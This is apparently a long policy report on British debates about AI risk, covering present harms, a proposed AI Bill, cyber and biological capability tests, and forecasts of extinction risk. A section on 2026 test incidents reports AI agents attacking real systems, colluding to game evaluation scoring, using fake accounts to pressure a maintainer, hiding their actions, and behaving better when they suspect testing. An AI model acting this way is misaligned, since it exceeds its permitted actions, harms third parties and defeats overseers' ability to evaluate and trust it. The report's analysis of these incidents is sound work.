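The committee does not appear to have revised its estimates. In a follow-up in May 2024, its chair pressed ministers on copyright and competition (House of Lords Communications Committee, *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*). In the November debate, Baroness Healy, a Labour member, commended the report's recommendations to the new government (Parallel Parliament). The clearest change of emphasis has come from Viscount Camrose, who was AI minister when he gave evidence to the committee and now supports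 ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* on the risk of extinction. The committee wrote its report as a judgement about the models of early 2024, and it remains one.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a more durable argument for scepticism. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, and they think people can stay in control of it using methods that engineers and regulators mostly already understand.

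In their argument about speed, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish several stages of what people tend to call "AI progress". Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations eventually rearrange their work around them. The last stage is slow. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first, and saw large gains only decades later, when they redesigned whole factories. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They expect adoption to be slower still where mistakes can kill people, as in medicine.

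They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power. A very capable system can do little harm if it has no money, few permissions and no access to important machinery, so they want developers to limit what AI systems may do, monitor them and keep ways of stopping them. They also doubt that a dangerously misguided system would reach a position of power unnoticed. A company would normally try it on less important work first, where it would fail if it misunderstood its instructions.

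Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, which means making society better able to absorb attacks and accidents whatever their cause. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few licensed developers, because the knowledge will spread anyway and the restrictions would concentrate power. They would also reject the insurance calculation. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from the records of millions of houses, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so they regard any estimate of the chance of extinction as too unreliable to guide policy. This is a fair objection to treating 1% as a measurement, but it applies equally to confidence that the chance is close to zero.

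The blogger Scott Alexander, writing with the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in July 2025 that AI was already spreading unusually fast because doctors, lawyers and programmers had started using chatbots without waiting for their employers to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor answered critics that September in a guide to their essay. They said "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable, and maintained their distinction between trying a tool and rebuilding an organisation around it.

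Two months later they published a joint article with some of those forecasters, including Daniel Kokotajlo, setting out where they agreed. Both sides accepted that AI would not be a normal technology if companies soon built and deployed systems that could do practically everything people can. They also supported transparency, auditing and a greater capacity for governments to track what AI companies are doing. So they disagree largely about whether AI that capable is coming soon, and much less about whether governments should have a right to that information.

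The argument about slow adoption seems right for hospitals and councils. It is weakest for AI companies, which have the skills to use a new model immediately and don't need anyone's approval. They already use AI to build their next models, so a dangerous acceleration could begin there while most British businesses were still deciding whether to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that escapes from test networks are ordinary computer security failures, which companies can fix with ordinary security measures. That may be right, but someone still has to make sure companies take those measures.

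### Objections to Bletchley and to AISI's new remit

The claim that catastrophic risk distracts from present harms became prominent in Britain just before the Bletchley summit of November 2023. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and experts signed an open letter to Rishi Sunak calling the summit a "missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter. The signatories objected that the guest list favoured a few large companies and left out the workers and communities most affected by AI. They argued that AI was already harming people, such as those sacked or refused a loan by an algorithm.

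Other critics disliked the summit for nearly the opposite reason. ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’* quotes Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar, two think tank analysts who called the focus on existential risk "misguided" because they wanted Britain to concentrate on innovation and faster adoption. The signatories of the open letter would be unlikely to have welcomed that. "Distraction" can mean drawing attention away from protecting people or away from growth, and the two complaints lead to very different laws.

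Before the two-day AI Safety Summit, Sunak's government said that it did not mean to play down bias or misinformation, but that existing international bodies and each country's domestic policy were better places to deal with them. This was a reasonable way to plan the summit, but it has proved a poor description of British policy because the UK has not passed the expected domestic AI law.

A similar argument followed in February 2025, when Peter Kyle took bias out of AISI's work. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, warned that this would leave a range of harms to people unaddressed. This case supports the critics, because a public body stopped covering a present harm. But Kyle also set up a team with the Home Office to study crimes that were already happening, such as fraud and the use of AI to make child abuse images, so the new focus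 was not only on extinction.

### The human rights committee's findings

The Joint Committee on Human Rights makes the strongest British case for putting present harms first. It published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026, after receiving more than 70 written submissions and holding ten evidence sessions. The committee is concerned that AI can harm many people very quickly, often without their knowing a machine was involved, and that the worst effects fall on groups who already face discrimination.

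The committee concentrates on the rights to equality, privacy and an effective remedy. It heard that prison authorities' profiling tools disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic prisoners, and that cameras scan and recognise people's faces in public places without their consent. The right to an effective remedy suffers because a worker flagged by software for discipline may never learn why, and may not know whether to complain to the employer, the software company or a regulator.

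One British case gives some idea of the scale of present harms. In 2024 the privacy group Big Brother Watch obtained official figures on an algorithm that the Department for Work and Pensions used to choose housing benefit claims for investigation. About two-thirds of the claims it flagged as high risk over three years turned out to be legitimate. More than 200,000 people faced unnecessary checks, and the department spent about £4.4 million on checks that saved no money.

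The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the facial recognition software that police use to search their national database of custody photographs. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women the rate was 9.9%. Officers are supposed to check each match before acting on it. The Home Office said in December 2025 that it had bought replacement software without significant bias.

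MLex's *UK told to tighten facial recognition rules after committee calls for safeguards* (2025) reports that the committee wrote to ministers that month, asking how they would respond to the evidence of racial bias and for clear limits on when police could put children on watchlists. Biometric Update's *UK rights committee questions police use of FRT on children, bias report* says an investigation by Liberty and The Times had found 1,600 incidents in which police put images of 12- to 18-year-olds on watchlists for live facial recognition. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, told the committee's inquiry that the equality regulator had already concluded that the Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition was incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights.

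The third case is about redress. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats, lost access to the app in 2021 after its facial checks repeatedly failed to confirm who he was. He brought a discrimination claim with money from the equality regulator and his union, and it took nearly three years to get a payment from Uber, which settled in 2024. Few couriers could pursue a claim with that much support for that long. Because Uber settled, no tribunal ruled on whether the software was discriminatory.

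None of these systems was a frontier model, so a law that applied only to the most powerful AI would not have changed any of the three cases.

### The proposed AI Bill

The committee wants a dedicated AI Bill whose demands increase with the risk. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, sets out the main elements:

- Low-risk uses, such as planning a party or shopping, would face light requirements.
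- The law would ban some practices outright, including subliminal techniques, software that infers people's emotions, and inappropriate profiling. Ministers would consult the public on the exact list.
- Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them.
- Developers, suppliers and users would all have to look for and prevent serious risks, with duties that matched their role.
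- Organisations would have to say when they were using AI in ways that significantly affected people, and explain what it was for.

In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights also wants better protection against automated decisions. It does not think putting a person somewhere in the process is enough, since an official who approves every recommendation without examining it adds very little. A single independent regulator would take complaints, write codes of practice and punish companies that broke the rules, and it could take a system off the market.

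If this law had been in force when the benefits department introduced its housing algorithm, the department would probably have needed approval first. It would have had to show how often the algorithm was wrong and whether its mistakes fell more heavily on some groups. Claimants would have known that software had selected them, and they could have complained to one regulator instead of working out which of several was responsible. The department might still have decided that a one-in-three success rate was good enough, but it would have had to defend that decision before 200,000 people went through the checks.

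A regulator with this remit would cover recruitment software, police cameras and chatbots as well as frontier models. Whether it could handle that workload would depend a lot on the lighter rules the committee insists on for low-risk uses. Ministers have not accepted the plan. Privacy International complains in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the two-month deadline for a response passed "with no commitments". When ministers did reply, they defended the existing regulators.

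### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, have tested part of the crowding-out claim. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) describes three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers registered their plans in advance, showed some participants news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat and others headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and then asked how worried they were about various risks.

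The headlines about catastrophic risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms to begin with.

A sample of this size would have revealed any large distraction effect. Each experiment had about 3,600 participants, or perhaps 1,000 in each group. Comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect a change of about an eighth of a standard deviation, which would move a person of average concern to about the 45th percentile. The experiments could have missed a smaller effect. They could also have missed one that built up over years of news coverage, because participants read a few headlines and answered questions straight afterwards.

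The experiments also measured concern, which people can have about several things at once, whereas parliamentary time, money and staff have to be divided. An hour the Commons spends on one bill is not available for another, and an engineer testing a model on nerve agents cannot check recruitment software for bias at the same time. The government could therefore stop working on discrimination even if voters cared about it as much as ever.

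There is little sign that concern about catastrophic risk has crowded present harms out of parliamentary time. Peers held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026, as Baroness Foster noted in the second (Westminster Brief), but the human rights committee spent more than a year on its inquiry and questioned three national regulators in a single session. The laws Parliament has passed, including the new powers over chatbots, also concern present harms.

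Funding seems to give the critics a stronger argument, because ministers have found money for frontier testing more easily than for equality enforcement. AISI's budget is around £66 million a year, almost four times the roughly £17 million that the Equality and Human Rights Commission has for all its work, including AI. But the commission had about £70 million when it opened in 2007, and most of the cuts came years before the Bletchley summit, so AISI's budget cannot have caused them. Nobody has shown that equality enforcement would have received AISI's money if it had not gone to frontier testing.

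Several people who gave evidence to the human rights committee instead attributed the neglect of present harms to the government's enthusiasm for growth. Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, criticised the government's "very optimistic and commercial-focused" outlook, according to Computer Weekly. Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be* also found that economic performance and innovation seemed to be the main motives for adopting AI in public services. Their explanation fits the record better, because a government in a hurry to adopt AI has reasons to avoid strict rules on both recruitment software and frontier models, and Britain has strict rules on neither.

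Crowding out is more plausible when ministers choose what goes into a bill, because a government that passes one AI Act is unlikely to bring in another for some years. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness said that ministers had described their promised bill as about "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected it to be too narrow to deal with the effects of systems such as ChatGPT. A narrow frontier law could let a minister say that Parliament had dealt with AI, while leaving the next person in Manjang's position no better off. The reverse could also happen if ministers passed a law on deepfakes and facial recognition and treated the problem of frontier AI as solved.

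### Sobel's two campaigns

Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, introduced the bill to ban superintelligence. The committee agreed the text of its report the next day, with Lord Alton of Liverpool chairing the meeting.

The report itself recommends banning very powerful AI. Rijo quotes a passage saying the bill would prohibit developing systems such as artificial general intelligence and superintelligence if they risked "widespread and very serious harm", including by evading human control. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, so this prohibition could cover systems much less capable than those in Sobel's own bill. It appears alongside the bans on emotion inference and improper profiling, as another way of protecting human rights.

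Sobel's influence may explain some of this, but the committee's interest in the subject did not come only from him. Lord Alton, who chaired the inquiry's early sessions, said in October 2025 that he had quoted Stephen Hawking's and Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about existential threats (Alton (2025), in *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights*). The committee also heard from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control superintelligence (Joint Committee on Human Rights). Ten members from both Houses attended the meeting at which the committee agreed the report.

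The same combination appears outside Westminster. On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for international red lines on AI, warned of existential risk, and complained that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over the technology (Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

All this is good evidence that the two agendas are compatible in principle. Both need a regulator that can examine a system before release. The human rights committee complains that no British regulator can, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee makes a similar complaint. The evidence that the agendas never compete is weaker. Backbenchers get few chances to introduce a bill, and Sobel used his for superintelligence rather than something closer to his committee's AI Bill. Neither was likely to become law, so the practical loss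 was small. Ministers deciding what goes into the government's programme would face a harder choice, but could avoid much of it by putting both sets of rules in one bill, as the committee suggests.

### Who benefits from the warnings

The claim that talk of catastrophe serves large companies is usually an argument about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the businesses it is supposed to control. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee described several ways this could happen with AI, none of which requires anyone to be dishonest. Companies may lobby for rules that keep out competitors. Officials who lack technical knowledge may depend on a small circle of industry experts, and people who share the same assumptions may stop challenging one another.

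The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned the committee against a "government-protected cartel" built on speculative claims about risk. ITPro quoted Baroness Stowell as saying that "exaggerated predictions of an AI driven apocalypse, coming from some of the tech firms" must not lead ministers to close down open-source development. Her worry is understandable because a company that warns of disaster is also advertising how powerful its products are.

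But the critics have interests too. The Lords committee noted that organisations might have reasons either to emphasise risks or to play them down. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, which would gain from lighter rules. In 2025 the firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the main backers of an American political fund, with more than $100 million, that opposes candidates who favour strict AI regulation. OpenAI had also opposed a Californian bill in 2024 that would have made developers of the largest models prepare safety plans. If leading companies warned of catastrophe mainly to obtain regulation, it would be odd for some of them to work so hard to resist it.

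Many people who want regulation are also independent of the AI companies. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Yoshua Bengio is an academic, and most of the British parliamentarians who support controls on superintelligence have no evident financial interest in the matter. ControlAI is a slightly less clear case because its backers include Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*), who was also an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. A ban on superintelligence is unlikely to raise the value of his shares, so self-interest is a poor explanation for his support. It would still be sensible for MPs to know who funds a campaign that drafts their bills.

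The warnings may be right or wrong whether or not the people giving them have a commercial motive. The capture argument is more useful for judging particular rules. A duty to report incidents gives large developers little advantage over small ones, while an expensive licence for every model could give them a large advantage. A rule that relies on companies' promises to assess themselves gives the biggest advantage to the least careful company.

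The Lords committee recommended that officials assess how new standards would affect competition, invite outside critics to challenge their plans, and publish proposed technical standards for consultation. It also called for more openness about conflicts of interest after examining the case of Ian Hogarth, the technology investor Sunak chose to lead the taskforce that became AISI. Hogarth had held stakes in AI companies and agreed to sell some of them. The committee found no suggestion that his holdings had influenced policy, but thought the public should have been told more about the arrangements. It asked the government to confirm within six months of any such appointment that the conflicts had been dealt with.

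## How strong is the evidence of a severe risk?

People who fear that AI will kill on a large scale usually have in mind cyber-attacks, biological weapons built with a model's help, or a system that people can no longer control. Researchers have tested what models can do in each of these areas, and a few real events show what models have done. It takes further assumptions to conclude from this evidence that AI could kill thousands of people, and most of the disagreement is about those assumptions.

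### Cyber-attacks in AISI's tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had improved significantly on multi-step attacks, in which a system has to find a way in, collect passwords and move from machine to machine. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps needed to take over AISI's smaller range, which it did in three of ten attempts. That network had weak defences.

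The results in December were much more worrying. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest range, a simulated company network, in every run they completed and without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never managed it. AISI had hardened the network and planted no weakness for attackers to find, so both models had to do original security research. The median cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

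The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave them extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. The lack of defenders probably matters most, because in a real company security staff and monitoring software look for intruders and can disconnect a machine when they notice something odd. The December result shows that the models can find and exploit weaknesses in a well-built network, but not how often they would succeed against active defenders.

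Safeguards only help while a company controls access to its model. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026. If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model will match Astra's hacking ability between March and June 2027, and users could then remove the open-weight model's safeguards.

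### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

Ministers' main example of a real AI-enabled attack is the one on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) on 26 November, but they have published little evidence of AI's role in it. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, compares their statements. Prime Minister Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools, and later in the same answer said that the government was "confirming" it. His office was more cautious, writing that these features "suggested" AI tools and that investigations were continuing.

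Nobody in government has named a suspect or identified the agency that made the assessment. Ministers also have not said whether AI helped human hackers or an AI agent carried out the attack by itself. Speed alone is weak evidence, because hackers have used automated scripts for decades.

The cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions locked benefits claimants out of online services. Services for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, came back after six days, but those for pensions and disability payments were still offline on 2 December, according to Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*. Regular payments continued, but some claimants reported missed or late ones, and 600 civil servants moved to staff the phone lines, according to Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026). The department had found no evidence that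 customers' data had been lost, although some of the affected systems held personal information.

Days before the attack, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin (2026), in *British government takes services offline following ‘cyber incident’*). But it stressed that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that organisations could protect themselves with basic security measures. A sceptic can fairly conclude that AI is making ordinary hacking easier, and that this calls for better passwords and prompt software updates more than for a law on superintelligence.

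The British state has not got the basics of cyber security right. Earlier in 2026 the government admitted that the public sector faced a "critically high" cyber risk, and that it could not meet its target of securing every government organisation against known weaknesses by 2030. An attacker who can exploit old weaknesses cheaply and at scale therefore has many targets. The NCSC has said that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

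Even a successful cyber-attack on infrastructure would normally fall far short of causing mass death. In June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals. Hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments, and one hospital trust later said that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that grades such events, estimates that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, the costliest in British history, did about £1.9 billion of damage. The government's catastrophic band starts at £10 billion, more than five times that amount.

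To kill more than 1,000 people, attackers would probably have to disable many hospitals, or the electricity supply, for days or weeks. AI could make this more likely by finding a flaw in software that all the targets use, or by attacking hundreds of organisations at once, leaving too few experts to help them all recover. Both are plausible, but no test has measured either. The evidence for a serious risk of billions of pounds in damage is much stronger than the evidence for a risk of thousands of deaths.

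### Models that attacked real systems during tests

In several incidents in 2026, AI models that were meant to attack simulated targets attacked real ones. The largest was in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

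Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between July and September. Its testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

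An incident at AISI was worse in that respect. Eastern Eye reports that, without being told to, models in AISI's recent tests attempted cyber-attacks, created fake identities and hid what they were doing. In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, running with internet access and with its cyber safeguards turned off, submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI said no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

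No investigator has reported a death or injury from any of these incidents. A sceptic could read them as laboratory accidents, because the testers had given the models offensive tasks, removed some of their restrictions and failed to keep them off the internet. On that reading, better containment would be enough, as Narayanan and Kapoor might argue. In a letter published by UK Parliament, Chi Onwurah also asks ministers how confident they are that developers test their models thoroughly enough before deployment.

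In AISI's follow-up study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), researchers replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 explicitly that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. It attacked just as often. When they asked the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. So confusion about what was real cannot fully explain its behaviour, and a model's ability to recognise harm in conversation is a poor guide to what it will do during a task.

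Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so they may have improved partly because they behave better when they think they are being watched. AISI has found that models can learn a lot about where they are. Its staff put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and tried to hide its origins. The agent still worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its human operators, and a timeline of some of the institute's research.

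The incidents show that current models sometimes cross clear boundaries to complete a task and that their developers do not always notice quickly. They are much weaker evidence that models aim to escape or gain power. In METR's account, the OpenAI agents were trying to get better test scores. Such behaviour is still dangerous in a system with access to something important, but people regained control each time.

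### AISI's letter and the automation of AI research

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, AISI's directors, wrote the letter that Burnham read from on 30 November (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They told him that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence that they will be adequate to control much more capable systems, as The Straits Times reports.

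This is a serious statement from a government's technical advisers, but it is easy to exaggerate. A lack of evidence that safety techniques will work on future systems is not evidence that they will fail. The directors also said only that AI "could" advance faster than people's ability to control it, and gave no probability.

The Straits Times attributes to the letter one of the stronger phrases in news coverage, that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript that Byrne published, however, those words are Burnham's own comment between two quotations, so they seem not to come from the letter. The passage he had just read out called the extent of future automation "highly uncertain", including whether AI could ever build better AI without people.

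The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, says that AI agents at the leading companies already write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose ideas and test them. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The worry is a feedback loop in which better AI does more research, and the research produces better AI.

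A faster loop would be dangerous in two ways. Models would acquire hacking and biological skills sooner, perhaps before anyone had measured those skills or tested safeguards against them. And as AI systems did more of the work, each generation would have more influence on the next, and fewer people would be in a position to spot a fault. AISI also accepts that there are reasons progress could slow.

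OpenAI has published some of the most specific figures on how much research AI now does. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These percentages cover only tasks that staff chose to delegate, so AI's share of all OpenAI's research is probably smaller.

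A simple calculation shows why the remaining human work matters so much. Suppose AI does a share *s* of a laboratory's work instantly, and people do the rest at their usual speed. The laboratory then works 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times as fast:

- If *s* is 46%, the speed-up is 1 ÷ 0.54, or about 1.9 times.
- If *s* is 90%, it is 10 times.
- If *s* is 99%, it is 100 times.

Automating the first 46% therefore makes less difference than going from 90% to 99%. This is a good reason to worry about full automation, but also a good reason not to treat today's figures as proof that an explosion has started. The formula also overstates AI's effect, because experiments take time to run and laboratories have a limited supply of chips.

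Google DeepMind's experience gives sceptics some support. Decrypt reported in October that the company had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But the following month the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is more accurate.

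The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop in July 2025 on how far the automation of AI research could go. Participants disagreed, and CSET's *When AI Builds AI* traces the disagreement to different assumptions, including about whether the tasks that are hardest to automate will hold back all the rest.

Many people inside the companies are worried enough to want government help. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. Their jobs let them see evidence that the public can't. But people who join AI companies may have had unusually high expectations of the technology before they joined, and they could want the ability to slow research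 down without expecting a disaster.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* provides some direct evidence on whether a model could survive outside its developer's control. It draws on two years of tests, including simplified versions of the tasks a model would need to complete to copy itself onto other computers. The best models' success rate on these tasks rose from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. In real conditions, a model would also have to pay for computing power and avoid detection for months, and the institute thought that success was unlikely at the time.

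For loss of control to kill thousands, a model would have to pursue a harmful aim, hide it from its developers, escape, keep itself running and then obtain the means to do great damage. Tests and incidents have shown parts of the earlier steps, separately and mostly in artificial conditions, but nothing has shown a model obtaining those means. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) sensibly argues that governments should take Anthropic's warnings seriously but should not let them become an excuse for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with China.

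AISI's knowledge of the most advanced models is also incomplete. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham in the Commons about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. If the report is right, the government's testers may know least about the newest models, which matter most.

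### Biological weapons

Biological misuse has the clearest route to mass death, because a contagious pathogen spreads by itself once someone releases it. It also has the least evidence from real events. There is no public case of anyone killing people with a biological weapon they made with an AI model's help.

Models do well on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test is a set of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, even with internet access (Götting et al., 2025). OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, scored 44% on the full test, and much stronger models have come out since.

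But answering questions about an experiment is easier than carrying it out. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the 1990s, but failed to make an effective biological weapon and killed people with nerve gas instead. Its failure fits the 2024 Lords committee's view that a model's instructions alone would not be enough.

The best experiment on this point supports that view, at least for older models. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them up to eight weeks to attempt tasks resembling the production of a virus. Half could use language models and the internet, and half only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference too small to be meaningful.

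So few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out a useful amount of help from AI. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group. The researchers combined the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The models tested are now more than a year out of date. Novices also may not be the people to worry about most, because somebody with a biology degree and a few years in a laboratory would be better able to use the advice.

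Specialists expect the risk to rise as models improve. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biosecurity and biology experts to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people worldwide. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model could match a team of top virologists on the written test. Over ten years, those annual chances amount to about 3% and 14%. Most of the experts did not expect such a model before 2030, but the institute concluded that o3 had probably already reached that level.

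The same experts thought that better safeguards on models and compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA could bring the annual risk back down to 0.4%. This seems the study's most useful result because, if it is roughly right, ordinary regulation could reduce much of the extra danger, and some of that regulation would apply to DNA suppliers rather than AI developers. However, safeguards on a company's own servers would do little about an open-weight model, and testers still get past them on closed models, as AISI reportedly did with Fable 5.

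### What forecasters think about extinction

The most useful forecasts for the comparison with nuclear weapons come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants included "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events, and specialists in particular risks. They debated for months and then gave probabilities for the period up to 2100. "Catastrophe" in the table means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

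| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters (median) | Specialists in that risk (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The two groups' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by a factor of about eight, and months of argument did little to bring them closer. But both thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. They disagreed about which was more likely to cause a catastrophe, with superforecasters more worried about nuclear weapons. The forecasts, including those of the more sceptical forecasters, therefore give some support to calling AI a risk "comparable to nuclear weapons", as long as the comparison is about extinction.

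*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), a larger survey, found similar disagreement among 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance. Most of those invited did not reply, and researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer.

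Some people are more pessimistic still. AJ Bell reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could pose a "species-ending risk" within ten years at more than 10%. This figure is one person's opinion, and it is vaguer than it sounds because it is the chance of a risk of extinction rather than of extinction itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to extinction estimates applies to all these figures, but the tournament provides a partial check because it also included short-term questions. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups had underestimated it, the superforecasters by more. This is a reason to distrust low estimates that depend on slow progress. It doesn't validate the high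 estimates, because the organisers found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on extinction.

### How the government ranks AI and nuclear risks

The National Risk Register, from which the Lords committee took its scale in 2024, scores each event from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact. The main bands are as follows:

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
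|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Officials assess malicious events over two years and accidents over five. They consider a "reasonable worst case" and combine deaths, costs and other effects, such as disruption to essential services, into one impact score.

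The register lists nuclear dangers as separate events, including an accident at a British nuclear site, a large attack using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, and a nuclear exchange between other countries that starts by miscalculation. The large attack has the highest impact score. AI has no equivalent entry. An AI-enabled attack on a hospital or power company would come under the register's entries for cyber-attacks, whoever or whatever carried it out.

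Ministers have instead classed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem that gradually weakens the economy, society or national security. The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025) covers 26 of these, including AI, but does not score them for likelihood and impact. Because most AI risks are covered in a separate document from nuclear weapons, with no common scale, officials have not ranked one above the other. The term "chronic risk" reasonably describes job losses or the slow spread of disinformation, but a sudden loss of control over AI would be an emergency.

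Suppose officials added an AI entry in which criminals use an AI agent to shut down hospital systems and part of the electricity grid in January. Restoring them takes two weeks, 2,000 people die and the damage comes to £20 billion. Based on deaths and costs alone, the impact score would be 5.

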